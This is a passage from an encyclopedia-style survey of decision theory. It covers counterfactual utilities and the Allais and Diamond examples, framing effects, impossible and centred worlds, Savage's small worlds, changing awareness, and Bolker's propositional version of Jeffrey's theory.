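An example shows roughly why two constant acts might be enough. Suppose the shopper can win a large or a small prize in any weather, and the weather doesn't affect how much she values the prizes. Bets with these prizes reveal her credences. We can then measure how much she values "lemonade in hot weather" by looking for a gamble between the two prizes that she would find equally good if the weather were hot. This doesn't require her to consider getting lemonade in cold weather.

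Their theory still allows the agent to combine acts, following one act in some states and another in the rest. This is harmless when an outcome includes only the weather, because each outcome stays in its own state. It can fail when an outcome depends on what would have happened in another state. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an example from the economist Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. A doctor could toss a coin and give the kidney to Bob on heads and Ann on tails, or the other way round. Both acts can produce the outcome "Bob gets the kidney, and Ann had a fair chance". If we combine the heads part of the first act with the tails part of the second, Bob gets the kidney however the coin lands, yet the outcome still includes Ann having had a fair chance.

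Jeffrey's theory avoids these difficulties, because the agent only has to rank propositions that she thinks could be true.

### Caring about what would have happened

Many people think that tossing a coin for the kidney is better than giving it directly to either patient. Suppose "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney" both have utility 6. The toss then has expected utility 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, no better than giving it directly to Bob, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Bradley and Stefánsson note that the toss can't be better under Buchak's theory either, since no lottery in that theory is worth more than its best prize.

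Broome would add fairness to the description of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the description should be richer, but they want it to explain what makes the outcome fair. If the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, the outcome is fair because Ann would have got it on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson treat such facts about what would have happened as objects of belief and desire in their own right.

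A possibility in the model is a sequence of worlds. The first is the actual world, and each of the others is the world that would be actual if some supposition were true. With only one supposition, A, each possibility is a pair ⟨w, v⟩, where v is a world in which A is true. If there are five worlds and A is true in three of them, the pairs form a grid with five rows, one for each w, and three columns, one for each v. An ordinary proposition, such as "B is true", is a set of rows, and "if A were true, B would be true" is a set of columns. A condition called centring requires v to be w itself if A is true in w. This leaves nine of the fifteen pairs, one for each of the three worlds where A is true and three for each of the other two.

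Credences and utilities now belong to sequences, and Jeffrey's rule works as before. For the kidney, the utilities might be as follows.

| Who gets the kidney | Who would have got it if the coin had landed the other way | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Ann | 10 |
| Ann | Bob | 10 |
| Bob | Bob | 6 |
| Ann | Ann | 6 |

The toss leads to one of the first two rows and is worth 10. Giving the kidney to Bob or to Ann regardless of the coin is worth 6.

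Allais's preferences work in the same way. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, someone with these preferences values a world in which she makes a risky choice and wins nothing less if she would have been certain to win something by choosing differently. The difference between 0 and −40 in the earlier calculation is then a difference between two pairs of worlds that may have the same first member. On this account the two paradoxes have a common source, whereas Broome's method needs regret for one and fairness for the other. Bradley and Stefánsson don't claim to explain why people care about what might have happened.

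Caring about what would have happened is different from disliking the feeling of regret. Suppose a friend chooses between L₁ and L₂ for her, and she will never learn what the alternative was. If she dislikes only the feeling, an unlucky L₁ ticket is an ordinary loss with utility 0. L₁ is then worth 100.32, and her friend should choose it over L₂. If she minds the lost certainty itself, he should still choose L₂.

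A world that leaves no question open arguably already settles what would have happened, which would make sequences unnecessary. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that including such facts in a world leads to contradictions when the world's description of what would have happened disagrees with the worlds that would in fact have been actual. A theory on which a world's other facts determine what would have happened could avoid these contradictions, and the utilities of single worlds could then represent Allais's preferences. Sequences still make clear which facts the agent is responding to, but they don't fully answer the charge of emptiness, because the model doesn't determine which of these concerns are reasonable.

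Bradley and Stefánsson also show that, given centring, two conditions are necessary and jointly sufficient for Jeffrey's theory to become standard expected utility theory. One is that once it is settled what is actually the case, what would have been the case otherwise must make no difference to desirability. Allais's and Diamond's preferences both violate this condition. The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence on similar grounds in 1952. He argued that since heads and tails can't both come up, a choice between prizes for heads shouldn't be "contaminated" by the prizes for tails.

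The other condition is about belief and is not part of Samuelson's argument. What is actually the case must be probabilistically independent of what would have been the case under any false supposition. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and you open the left one. Your credence that it is empty is ½, and so is your credence that you would have won by opening the right one. If these were independent, as the condition requires, your credence in both together would be ¼. It is ½, because each is true exactly when the other is.

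Beliefs like these can make news about what would have happened matter even to someone who never regrets anything. In another of their examples, you eat at one restaurant and then hear that hygiene was terrible at another. You know both have the same owner, so this is bad news about your own dinner.

Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality doesn't require people to maximise expected utility. A defender could reply that their definition applies the rule to incomplete outcomes, and that a complete description of your dinner would already include the state of the kitchen. This reply resolves the restaurant example. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that even for fully specific outcomes, the standard theory needs facts to be independent of what would have happened otherwise, and the example of the two boxes shows why that is implausible. Jeffrey's rule needs neither fully specific outcomes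 nor this independence, so it can still calculate the value of an incomplete outcome for someone who cares about what might have been.

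## Can sets of worlds express everything a person wants?

Two descriptions that hold in exactly the same worlds must have the same desirability, however finely we divide the possibilities, because Jeffrey's rule calculates desirability by averaging over worlds, regardless of wording. But people sometimes value equivalent descriptions differently.

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave students a short questionnaire about a disease likely to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D.

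| Programme | Description | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die | 78% |

Programmes A and C are the same, as are B and D. If the two groups were alike, at least half the people would have chosen the sure programme in one wording and the gamble in the other, since 72% and 78% add up to 50 points more than 100%. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

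They explain it this way: people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra life counts for less the further the total is from that point. Suppose people value a number of lives by its square root. Saving 200 is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5/3, or about 8.2, so people prefer the sure programme. Counted as losses, 400 deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so they prefer the gamble.

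### Is the difference an error?

Tversky and Kahneman treat the reversal as an inconsistency. They compare it to a view of two mountains, where the nearer one may look taller without being taller. One of their other experiments supports them. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

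Most people (73%) chose both the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so it is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. People seem to give up such preferences once they see the combined gambles.

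The disease problem is less clear-cut, because a respondent might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would be a good reason to prefer A to C. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) describes a medical experiment by McNeil and colleagues to which this doubt applies less. People chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One version said how many of 100 patients would be alive after the treatment, after a year and after five years, while the other said how many would have died. Only 18% preferred radiation when they read about survival, but 44% did when they read about deaths.

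One could also make these preferences consistent by including the wording in the outcome, as other people do with regret. This is right for a patient who cares how his doctor speaks to him, but implausible in the disease case, because hardly anyone thinks the wording of a questionnaire matters as much as hundreds of lives.

So the error view seems right about the disease case. But we can't use it to tell whether a person who chose A and would also have chosen D really prefers the sure programme or the gamble. To find out what she values, we have to show her both wordings and ask again.

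### Preferences among sentences

Other theorists make the objects of preference finer than sets of worlds. For Blume and colleagues, a choice is a short program, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares, else buy none". The condition after "if" is a sentence, not a set of states. A patient may not realise that "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are equivalent, and the formal language does not require him to. In the model, his states of the world can therefore include some in which only one of the two sentences is true. To model a patient who does realise it, we add the equivalence as an axiom.

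*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) also uses sentences to describe the results of acts. The act do(φ) makes the sentence φ true, without specifying how. The paper's example is do(the minimum wage is $15), which leaves open whether businesses will close. The agent settles such questions with a selection function, which maps each state to the "closest" state in which φ is true.

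In the painting example, suppose the four rows of the agent's table are the ways things may turn out if she does nothing, which is worth 5.6 to her. If a friend would give her a painting, do(painting) maps each row without a painting to the row with a painting and the same debts, and is worth 6.8, as in causal decision theory. If she would have to borrow money to buy one, it maps both rows without a painting to "painting, in debt", and is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Two people with the same credences and utilities can therefore disagree about an act because they imagine different ways of carrying it out. Bjorndahl and Halpern hope to model such disagreements in future work.

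Their theorem starts only from an agent's preferences among acts of this kind, including acts with "if" and "else". She must be able to compare any two acts, and her preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Cancellation: suppose two lists of acts prescribe the same sentences, equally often, in every state. If each act on the first list except the last is at least as good as its partner on the second, then the last act on the second list must be at least as good as its partner on the first.
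- Making a sentence true only when it is true already is as good as doing nothing.
- Given a full description of the current state, doing something ambiguous is as good as doing one of its more precise versions.
- Closeness between states, as her preferences reveal it, is transitive.

There are then states, credences P, a utility function u and a selection function such that, for any acts a and b, she considers a at least as good as b if and only if

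Σ P(s) · u(a(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) · u(b(s)),

where a(s) is the state that a leads to from s. Savage assumed a list of states and outcomes, whereas here they come out of the proof.

The theorem shows that an agent's choices fit some credences and utilities, but it doesn't identify the ones she really has, so it is of limited use for discovering her values. The proof works with almost any credences that give every full description of the facts a probability above zero, because the utilities can be adjusted to compensate. Each state is also a pair that records how things are now and how they were before the act, so the agent with four rows needs 16 states.

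The model also can't represent an agent who values logically equivalent sentences differently. Bjorndahl and Halpern imagine that people might react differently to "every citizen is paid at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner pays employees at least $15 an hour". The model allows this if the two are separate basic sentences, because logic alone doesn't connect them. But the axiom about ambiguous acts makes do(φ) and do(ψ) equally good whenever φ and ψ are logically equivalent. In *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, a follow-up that adds sequences of acts, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) point out that their cancellation axiom has the same consequence.

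### Impossible worlds

Nobody notices every logical equivalence. In an example from Blume and colleagues, one act gives a prize if "(t₁ and t₂) or t₃" is true, and another gives the same prize if "not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))" is true, where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are sentences. The two conditions are equivalent, but few people would see that without working it out.

To model someone who doesn't, Blume and colleagues allow states in which one of the conditions is true and the other false. Philosophers call these impossible worlds. The main theorems of *Constructive Decision Theory* still hold, provided that only a fixed, finite set of sentences can appear as conditions in the agent's choices.

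Impossible worlds can even account for the disease problem. If a world's utility is minus the number of deaths, both gambles are worth −400. A respondent who hasn't done the subtraction might give a credence of, say, 0.1 to a world in which exactly 200 of the 600 are saved but nobody dies. Programme A is then worth 0.9 × (−400) + 0.1 × 0 = −360, which is better than the gamble. If he gives the same credence to a world in which exactly 400 die but nobody is saved, and values that world at −600, Programme C is worth 0.9 × (−400) + 0.1 × (−600) = −420, which is worse than the gamble.

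Impossible worlds make it a little too easy to distinguish between outcomes. According to *Impossible Worlds*, we need a world for any set of sentences if we want all the fine distinctions that thought requires. Ten logically equivalent sentences would then give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of world, instead of the two that ordinary logic allows, and each kind could have its own utility. It is also hard to say what it would mean to want an impossible world to be actual.

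*The Logic of Framing Effects* (Berto and Özgün, 2023) instead distinguishes beliefs by their topic, and separates beliefs active in working memory from those unused in long-term memory. Two sentences true in the same worlds may then differ because one is about survival and the other about death.

Some equivalences can't be discovered by logic. El Greco's real name was Doménikos Theotokópoulos. On a common view of names, "this painting is by El Greco" and "this painting is by Theotokópoulos" are true in the same worlds, but a collector who doesn't know the second name may want the first sentence to be true and not care about the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) calls a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes necessarily equivalent contents in this way. In *Utility and framing* (2010), Weirich argues that an option's utility is relative to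 how it is specified, even for an agent who reasons perfectly and lacks only empirical information, and he rewrites the laws of utility to allow for this.

A defender of ordinary worlds can reply that the collector is unsure what the name refers to. In some worlds she can't rule out, "Theotokópoulos" names an obscure painter whose work she doesn't want. Her two attitudes then concern different sets of ordinary worlds. This reply seems good for names, but it is harder to believe that someone who gets a sum wrong is only confused about words.

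If equivalent descriptions may differ in value, we lose much of what made sets of worlds useful. "Painting" and "no painting" no longer form a partition, since an impossible world may contain both or neither, so we can't calculate the value of "anything at all" from theirs. A person can also pay to end up where he started. Suppose a health minister has adopted C. He pays a small sum to switch to D, hears D described as B, and pays again to switch to A, which is the same programme as C. If he notices this, he has a reason to revise one of his preferences, but that reason is missing from a theory that accepts both preferences as they are.

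### Wanting something for oneself

A different problem arises even for an agent who knows all of logic. "There is a painting on my wall" can be true when one person says it and false when her neighbour does, although both live in the same world.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know which world they inhabit, and so know every proposition true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but not a new true proposition, because he already knows them all.

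Lewis makes the same point about desire. Suppose both gods want their world to be exactly as it is, but neither cares which god he is. Then suppose one of them starts wanting to live on the tallest mountain. He already had an attitude to every proposition, so the object of this additional desire is not a set of worlds.

The remedy is to use centred worlds. Lewis credits the idea to W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. One possible world may contain a cat like him on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so he seems both to want and to fear that world. If we mark a cat in the world, the confusion disappears. A centred world is a triple ⟨w, i, t⟩ of a world, a person in it and a time, and the agent's utility function assigns a number to each triple. Jeffrey's rule becomes

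Des(A) = Σ P(⟨w, i, t⟩ | A) · u(w, i, t),

where A is now a set of centred worlds and the sum runs over its members. An ordinary proposition is a special case, a set that contains either every centre of a given world or none of them. Lewis thinks that decision theory otherwise changes very little.

Suppose the agent with the painting lives in one of two identical flats. The tenants' memories and surroundings are so alike that she can't tell which tenant she is. Neither tenant has any debt. A gallery will deliver one painting, to flat 1 in world w and to flat 2 in world v.

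| | She is the tenant of flat 1 | She is the tenant of flat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World w: painting in flat 1 | 10 | 8 |
| World v: painting in flat 2 | 8 | 10 |

World w has no single correct utility, because it is worth 10 to her in one position and 8 in the other. If she thinks both positions equally likely, w and v each have desirability 9, and she has no reason to prefer one to the other. If she learns that she lives in flat 1, the desirability of w rises to 10 and that of v falls to 8, but the utilities of the four centred worlds stay the same. A complete world is therefore an incomplete outcome, because its value depends on her beliefs about which position she is in.

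Such uncertainty can affect what a person should do. In another of Lewis's examples, which he adapts from the philosopher John Perry, Rudolf Lingens has lost his memory in a library. He has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. The one at Stanford should go downstairs to get out, and the one at Harvard should go up. If both go down, one escapes and the other doesn't, in the same world. Lingens wants to be the one who escapes, and a ranking of worlds can't represent that.

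Time matters for similar reasons. Lewis, who was working on graduate admissions, looked forward to the evening when he would sit by the fire and think, "Thank goodness that's over!" He already knew when the work would end, so he wouldn't learn anything new about the world that evening. He wanted to be at a later time in the world. "Next year" in the painting example is also a centred phrase, because the year it refers to depends on when someone says it.

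Centred worlds can also help with preferences that depend on who is choosing. A guest may be glad for anyone else to take the last slice of cake but embarrassed to take it herself. *"Chooser dependant" preferences, and attitudes de se* (Ferrante 2008) uses Lewis's theory to include the chooser in the content of such preferences.

### Doing without centres

Some philosophers think ordinary worlds are enough. Haecceitists hold that two worlds can be alike in everything except which individual occupies which position. On this view, there is a second world just like w except that the two tenants have swapped places. The agent is then uncertain which of these worlds is actual. The four cells of the table become four ordinary worlds, with the same utilities as before.

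Lewis replies that this doesn't remove the gods' ignorance. Suppose the god on the tallest mountain knows that his world is W, and not the world V in which the gods have changed places. W still has two mountains, and he may not know which one he is on. He knows the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", but he doesn't know that those words would express it.

Other sceptics accept that this is puzzling but deny that it is a special puzzle about the self. They argue that the god knows something about a certain god under one description but fails to recognise that god under another, just as the collector fails to recognise El Greco under his real name. The same explanation should therefore cover both cases.

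Lewis's best evidence against this is another of Perry's characters, the mad Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Hume also believed that he was Hume, and their minds might match in every relevant way. But Hume was right and Heimson is wrong, although they share a world, so what they both believe can't be a set of worlds. A sceptic can answer that they have different beliefs, one about Hume and one about Heimson. Perry's theory accommodates both views by giving each belief two objects, one that the men share and one that they don't. Lewis admits that it works as well as his own theory but finds it more complicated.

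The choice between these views makes little difference to calculating values, because each has to distinguish the four cells of the table somehow. In everyday life the agent knows who she is and what the date is, so she can replace "my wall next year" with her name and a date. Sets of worlds are then precise enough for most purposes.

The replacement matters when someone else acts for her. Both tenants want "a painting on my wall", and in Lewis's sense they want the same thing, yet they compete for a single painting. A decorator who adopted her desire unchanged would want a painting on his own wall. To help her, he needs a description that picks her out, such as "the tenant of flat 1". She can't give him that description while she doesn't know which flat is hers.

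## How can anyone decide without describing whole worlds?

People often decide sensibly, though nobody has ever described a whole world. Savage considered what following his theory to the letter would require. A person would make only one decision, about how to live, by comparing every policy for the rest of her life, in its smallest details, under every possible state of the world. He called this "utterly ridiculous", because no human being could do anything remotely like it. Even planning a picnic or playing chess this way is beyond us.

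People deal with smaller problems instead. Savage calls the full set of states the grand world and a simplified version of it a small world. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. Owning the convertible is really a gamble, though all three options seem to have definite outcomes, because its value to Jones depends on things he doesn't yet know. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, but he will mind this less if he can arrange a long holiday somewhere warm. He wouldn't buy either car if he expected an illness in the family to leave him short of money, and he would be glad to own one if prices rose sharply. Savage thought that what people treat as final outcomes are typically gambles like this.

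To build a small world, we group the states of the grand world into cells and treat each cell as a single state. We then treat some acts of the grand world, such as owning the convertible and living with whatever follows, as outcomes. In this small world, a lottery ticket is an act that may win Jones a sedan, a convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. Each prize's expected utility averages over everything the small world leaves out.

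### A small world that gives bad advice

Suppose Jones's credence that he will get his holiday is 0.4, and that the holiday is the only other thing that affects how much he values a car.

| | Holiday (0.4) | No holiday (0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Sedan | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If he could have either car for free, he would need only the averages. The convertible is better, by 6 to 5, and he would reach the same answer by considering the two cases separately.

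Now suppose that he can accept one of two free bets. One wins him the convertible if he gets the holiday, and the other wins it if he doesn't. In a coarse model, "I win the convertible" is a single outcome worth 6:

- Betting on the holiday: 0.4 × 6 = 2.4
- Betting against it: 0.6 × 6 = 3.6

A refined model separates winning the convertible with a holiday from winning it without one:

- Betting on the holiday: 0.4 × 12 = 4.8
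- Betting against it: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

The coarse model would lead Jones to choose the wrong bet. That bet gives him a better chance of winning the convertible, but he would win it only when he had little use for it.

Savage states a condition that rules this out. For any two outcomes f and g of the small world, and any event B in it with a credence above zero,

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g).

Learning which small-world event is true must not change the expected difference in utility between two prizes. The convertible's expected utility is 6 higher than that of getting nothing, but 12 higher given the holiday, so the condition fails.

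Jones's choices may not reveal the failure. If he thinks clearly, he will bet on the holiday. An observer who assumes that the convertible is worth 6 to him in either case will then calculate his credence in the holiday as

Q(B) = P(B) · E(f − g | B) / E(f − g) = 0.4 × 12/6 = 0.8.

The coarse model gives both bets their correct values, 4.8 and 1.2, if it uses 0.8 instead of 0.4, but 0.8 is not Jones's credence. The downhearted Mr Smith's bets were misleading for the same reason. Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies his postulates, and a microcosm if it also gives the right credences and utilities. He found, to his surprise, that the utilities of a pseudo-microcosm are always right, so only the credences can be wrong.

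Offering the sedan as a prize would expose the error here. Jones would rather bet against the holiday to win a sedan (3 to 2), but he would rather bet on the holiday to win a convertible. This violates Savage's fourth postulate, which requires him to prefer betting on the same event whatever the prize. But this check doesn't reveal the error if every prize is a multiple of the same gamble, such as when the only other prize is exactly twice as good as the convertible in both cases, because all the bets are then distorted in the same way. Savage's own counterexample has this form.

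Savage admitted that nobody could verify his condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". The condition seems safe to assume for an ordinary lottery, since the numbers drawn don't affect how much anyone enjoys a car. He thought there was little danger of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he took the lack of a practical test as a reason for caution.

### What makes a small world good enough?

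James Joyce, in his 1999 book on causal decision theory, requires that small-world preferences be defensible in the grand world. Someone who relies on a simplified model should be committed to the view that she would keep the same preferences under a fuller description of the problem. Jones could not defend betting against the holiday this way.

Joyce also complains that many versions of causal decision theory need descriptions too detailed for anyone to reason with. He wants a formula that gives the same answer however the agent divides up the possibilities. Savage's formula doesn't do this when the states depend on the act, as with the student whose chance of passing depends on whether she studies. But even the formula Joyce wants needs the right values for coarse outcomes, and someone who has never thought about the holiday may not have them.

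People may also not have grand-world preferences for their choices to match. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) argues that people construct their preferences and probabilities, and the small worlds in which they make these judgements. By then, three decades of experiments had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates. Many theorists thought this irrelevant to a theory of how people ought to choose, but Shafer replies that Savage's argument relies on assumptions that the experiments refuted.

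Shafer treats an expected utility calculation as an argument by analogy: it compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The analogy is not always convincing, and sometimes other arguments are better. The analogy is weak for Jones's bets, because a roulette player's winnings are worth the same to him whichever number comes up. If Shafer is right, Jones may have had no utilities of 12 and 2 until he thought about the holiday. We can still apply Joyce's test by asking whether Jones's choice survives further thought, though not by comparing it with preferences he already had.

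Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage's theory applies only to small worlds. The distinction between small and large worlds comes from two proverbs that Savage discusses. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Binmore compares economists who use Savage's theory everywhere to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth, where the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180°.

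Binmore thinks that people reach consistent beliefs by revising snap judgements that conflict, as Savage did when his own answers to Allais's problem turned out to be inconsistent. A person can finish this revision only if she can examine in advance everything she might later learn. In a large world she can't do this. Newton, for example, could not have been expected to allow for a photon being in two places at once. An unexpected event may make her think through possibilities she had neglected, and she might then reasonably change her mind about which of two events is more likely, in a way that Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating credences on evidence) would not permit.

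Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to carry "look before you leap" to extremes, but Binmore reports him as saying this about applying his theory outside a small world. Savage also said that people who cross bridges as they come to them are still looking before they leap, but in a world they have made small by limiting their attention. So the two agree that the theory needs a small world, and Binmore objects to assuming that the small world will stay adequate. Binmore's criterion for a small world is also stricter than it looks. He counts games as small worlds almost by definition, but Savage gave chess as an example of a problem too large to plan in full.

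A limited model may sometimes be adequate even though the person using it will later become aware of propositions it leaves out. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) look for conditions on beliefs and preferences that separate the propositions a person is aware of from those she is not. If those conditions hold, she can follow a consistent strategy while her awareness grows.

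### Noticing a new distinction

Savage would repair an incomplete small world by enlarging it. A cook who isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette should consider four states instead of two, because the egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelette. This works if the cook already knows what he is unsure about, but Savage's theory doesn't cover someone who thinks of the question only later.

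*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) extends Savage's theory to people with limited awareness, who may overlook a possibility or think of it too coarsely. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may never think of a tsunami, or may think of one without asking which direction it would come from. People's awareness of outcomes can be limited in the same two ways.

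In Dietrich's model, the agent has different states, outcomes and preferences in different contexts. If the preferences satisfy six axioms based on Savage's, she maximises expected utility in every context, and three rules govern how her utilities and credences change:

- The utilities of outcomes that she still describes in the same way may change only in their unit and zero point.
- Her credences in events that she still describes in the same way keep their proportions.
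- Her credences in enough events with known objective probabilities, such as the results of coin tosses, never change.

For example, suppose the planner's credence is 0.9 in calm weather and 0.1 in a storm. If he then thinks of a tsunami and gives it 0.02, the other two credences become 0.882 and 0.098, still in the ratio of nine to one.

The rule for utilities applies if the agent with the painting starts to care about theft and splits only her best outcome, "painting, free of debt", in two. She may rescale the other three utilities, which were 2, 8 and 0, but the gap that was from 2 to 8 must remain three times the gap that was from 0 to 2. The rules don't restrict the values of the two new outcomes. Both could be better than the old outcome, although Jeffrey's rule would require the old outcome's value to lie between theirs.

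Dietrich calls agents "classical" if their coarse values are averages of finer ones, and treats them as a special case. He doubts that this case is realistic, because it is strange to evaluate an outcome as if you knew its parts when you aren't aware of them. He gives an example about credence in which someone considers the two ways a war could start between two countries and thinks each country unlikely to attack the other. If she only considers "war", she may think it likely. Similarly, the value someone gives to "a painting on the wall" may not be an average of any utilities she would accept after thinking about debts and thieves. Jeffrey's rule is then better understood as a way to correct her answer than as a description of how she reached it.

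The axioms also explain why people can ignore most distinctions. If two acts differ only when it rains, the agent's preference between them must not depend on whether she treats dry weather as one state or as seventeen. She also doesn't need the infinitely many states that Savage's theory requires, as long as she could divide her states further when necessary. For instance, she could split each state into 216 using the possible results of three throws of a die.

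### When refining one's values pays

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a theorem about when it is worth taking the time to look for new distinctions. It opens with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. They think they must divide it or fight over it, until they notice that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covered several outcomes, and one of them, giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind, suits both very well.

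In the model, an agent refines an act A by splitting it into two versions, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are propositions she had not considered and exactly one of them is true if A is. Let d₁ and d₂ be the desirabilities she will give the two versions, and let q be the credence she will then have in B₁ given A. She doesn't yet know these numbers, but she has beliefs about what they might be. The theorem makes two main assumptions about those beliefs:

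- **Reflection:** Des(A) = E[q · d₁ + (1 − q) · d₂], so she doesn't expect closer thought to make A look better or worse on average.
- **Refinement uncertainty:** she gives some positive credence to d₁ and d₂ being different.

If A is among her best current options and refining it has no drawbacks, the expected value of her best option after refining is strictly greater than A's value now. Before refining, she can only choose A as a whole, whose value is a weighted average of the values of its two versions. Afterwards, she can choose the better version, and when two values differ, the larger is greater than any average that gives weight to both.

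Suppose the agent's best option is to buy a painting, worth 6, and her next best is worth 5. She expects that if she thinks more closely, she will find two equally likely kinds of painting, one worth 9 and the other 3, though she can't yet say what distinguishes them. The average is still 6, but after refining she can buy the better kind and get 9.

If each refinement has a fixed cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue until the next gain is smaller than the cost. With gains of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on, and a cost of 1, she should refine twice, for a net gain of 2.5. This rule is hard to follow because she has to estimate the value of distinctions she has not yet noticed.

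The theorem also assumes that she can choose between the two versions of the act. A buyer can choose which kind of painting to buy, but Jones can't choose whether he gets his holiday. Distinguishing the two cases helped him only because it corrected his comparison of the bets.

Reflection is a demanding assumption too, since people may overrate options they have described only vaguely. Suppose the agent values buying a painting at 6, but would value either kind of painting at only 4 once she considered them separately. After refining, she takes the other option, worth 5. The value of her best option seems to have fallen, but she is better off, because by her considered values the painting would have been worth only 4. Refining can therefore help even when Reflection is false.

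London and Mohseni apply the same idea to conflicts between values. Someone who has to choose between compassion and honesty may discover an option that is at least as good as the others in both respects and better in one, so she no longer needs to weigh the two values against each other. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability if her beliefs already allow for a range of such discoveries. The result is modest because it assumes most of what it proves, but finding such an option is an alternative to inventing an exchange rate between compassion and honesty.

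The results for two people are stronger. In one bargaining example, each person starts with half of a good. If one turns out to care only about its first component and the other only about its second, they can both double their payoffs by trading. In two-person games where one player's gain is the other's loss, refinement raises the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium above zero, as long as the players think their interests might not be exactly opposed. A higher total doesn't guarantee that both players will gain, and the result doesn't apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep the players' interests opposed.

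### Leaving the future blank

Dietrich describes limited awareness by comparing it with a full set of states and outcomes, and London and Mohseni compare their agent with one who has considered every refinement. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2025) objects to relying on a universal space of possibilities. He thinks it unreasonable to suppose that any analyst could know that space, and points out that nobody can fully analyse even chess.

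Hammond represents a decision as a tree that branches at each choice and each uncertain event. The agent cuts off the branches she can't analyse and replaces each with an estimate of the value that a complete analysis would give it. She then works backwards from these estimates to her present choice, as she would from the values of final outcomes. Chess programs such as Stockfish have evaluated positions in a similar way.

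The tree may also grow in ways she could not have foreseen. Hammond's example is Odysseus, whose decision about the Sirens changes as the sorceress Circe gives him advice. An agent who ignores this possibility will switch abruptly from one model to the next. A more sophisticated agent lets her estimates reflect opportunities she can't yet describe. Hammond argues that the case for maximising expected utility in complete trees also applies to these shortened ones. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) continues this line of research, which began with attempts to justify expected utility by the possible consequences of behaviour in decision trees.

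The number at a cut has the same role as the 6 that Jones gives the convertible, and he doesn't have to calculate it from the utilities of worlds. He can guess it and then test the guess by asking what else might matter, such as the holiday, much as a chess player tests her evaluation of a position by looking a few moves further ahead. She could in principle continue until the game is won, lost or drawn, but no rule sets a point at which Jones would have no more questions to ask.

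## Do completely specified worlds have to exist?

A possible world is supposed to settle every question Jones could ask about the convertible, but perhaps every description of his future leaves something out. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, raises this doubt with one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may get cramp, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp is. If she gets cramp, she may drown, and so on. Broome accepts that complete possible worlds are plausible candidates for real outcomes, but he doesn't want a theory to take them for granted. Ethan Bolker put Jeffrey's theory into a form that doesn't mention them.

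### Starting from propositions

If propositions are sets of worlds, "and", "or" and "not" are operations on those sets. Bolker's version instead starts with the propositions and these three operations, which together form a Boolean algebra. The operations obey the usual laws of logic, and the algebra contains "not A" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. It also contains a necessarily true proposition, T, and a necessarily false one, F.

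The four rows of the painting table generate an algebra of 2⁴ = 16 propositions. Each single row is an atom, meaning that nothing in the algebra is more specific except F. Bolker's theorem requires a much larger algebra with two properties:

- It is atomless: for every proposition except F, there is a more specific one that isn't F either.
- It is complete: every collection of propositions in it, even an infinite one, has a disjunction in it.

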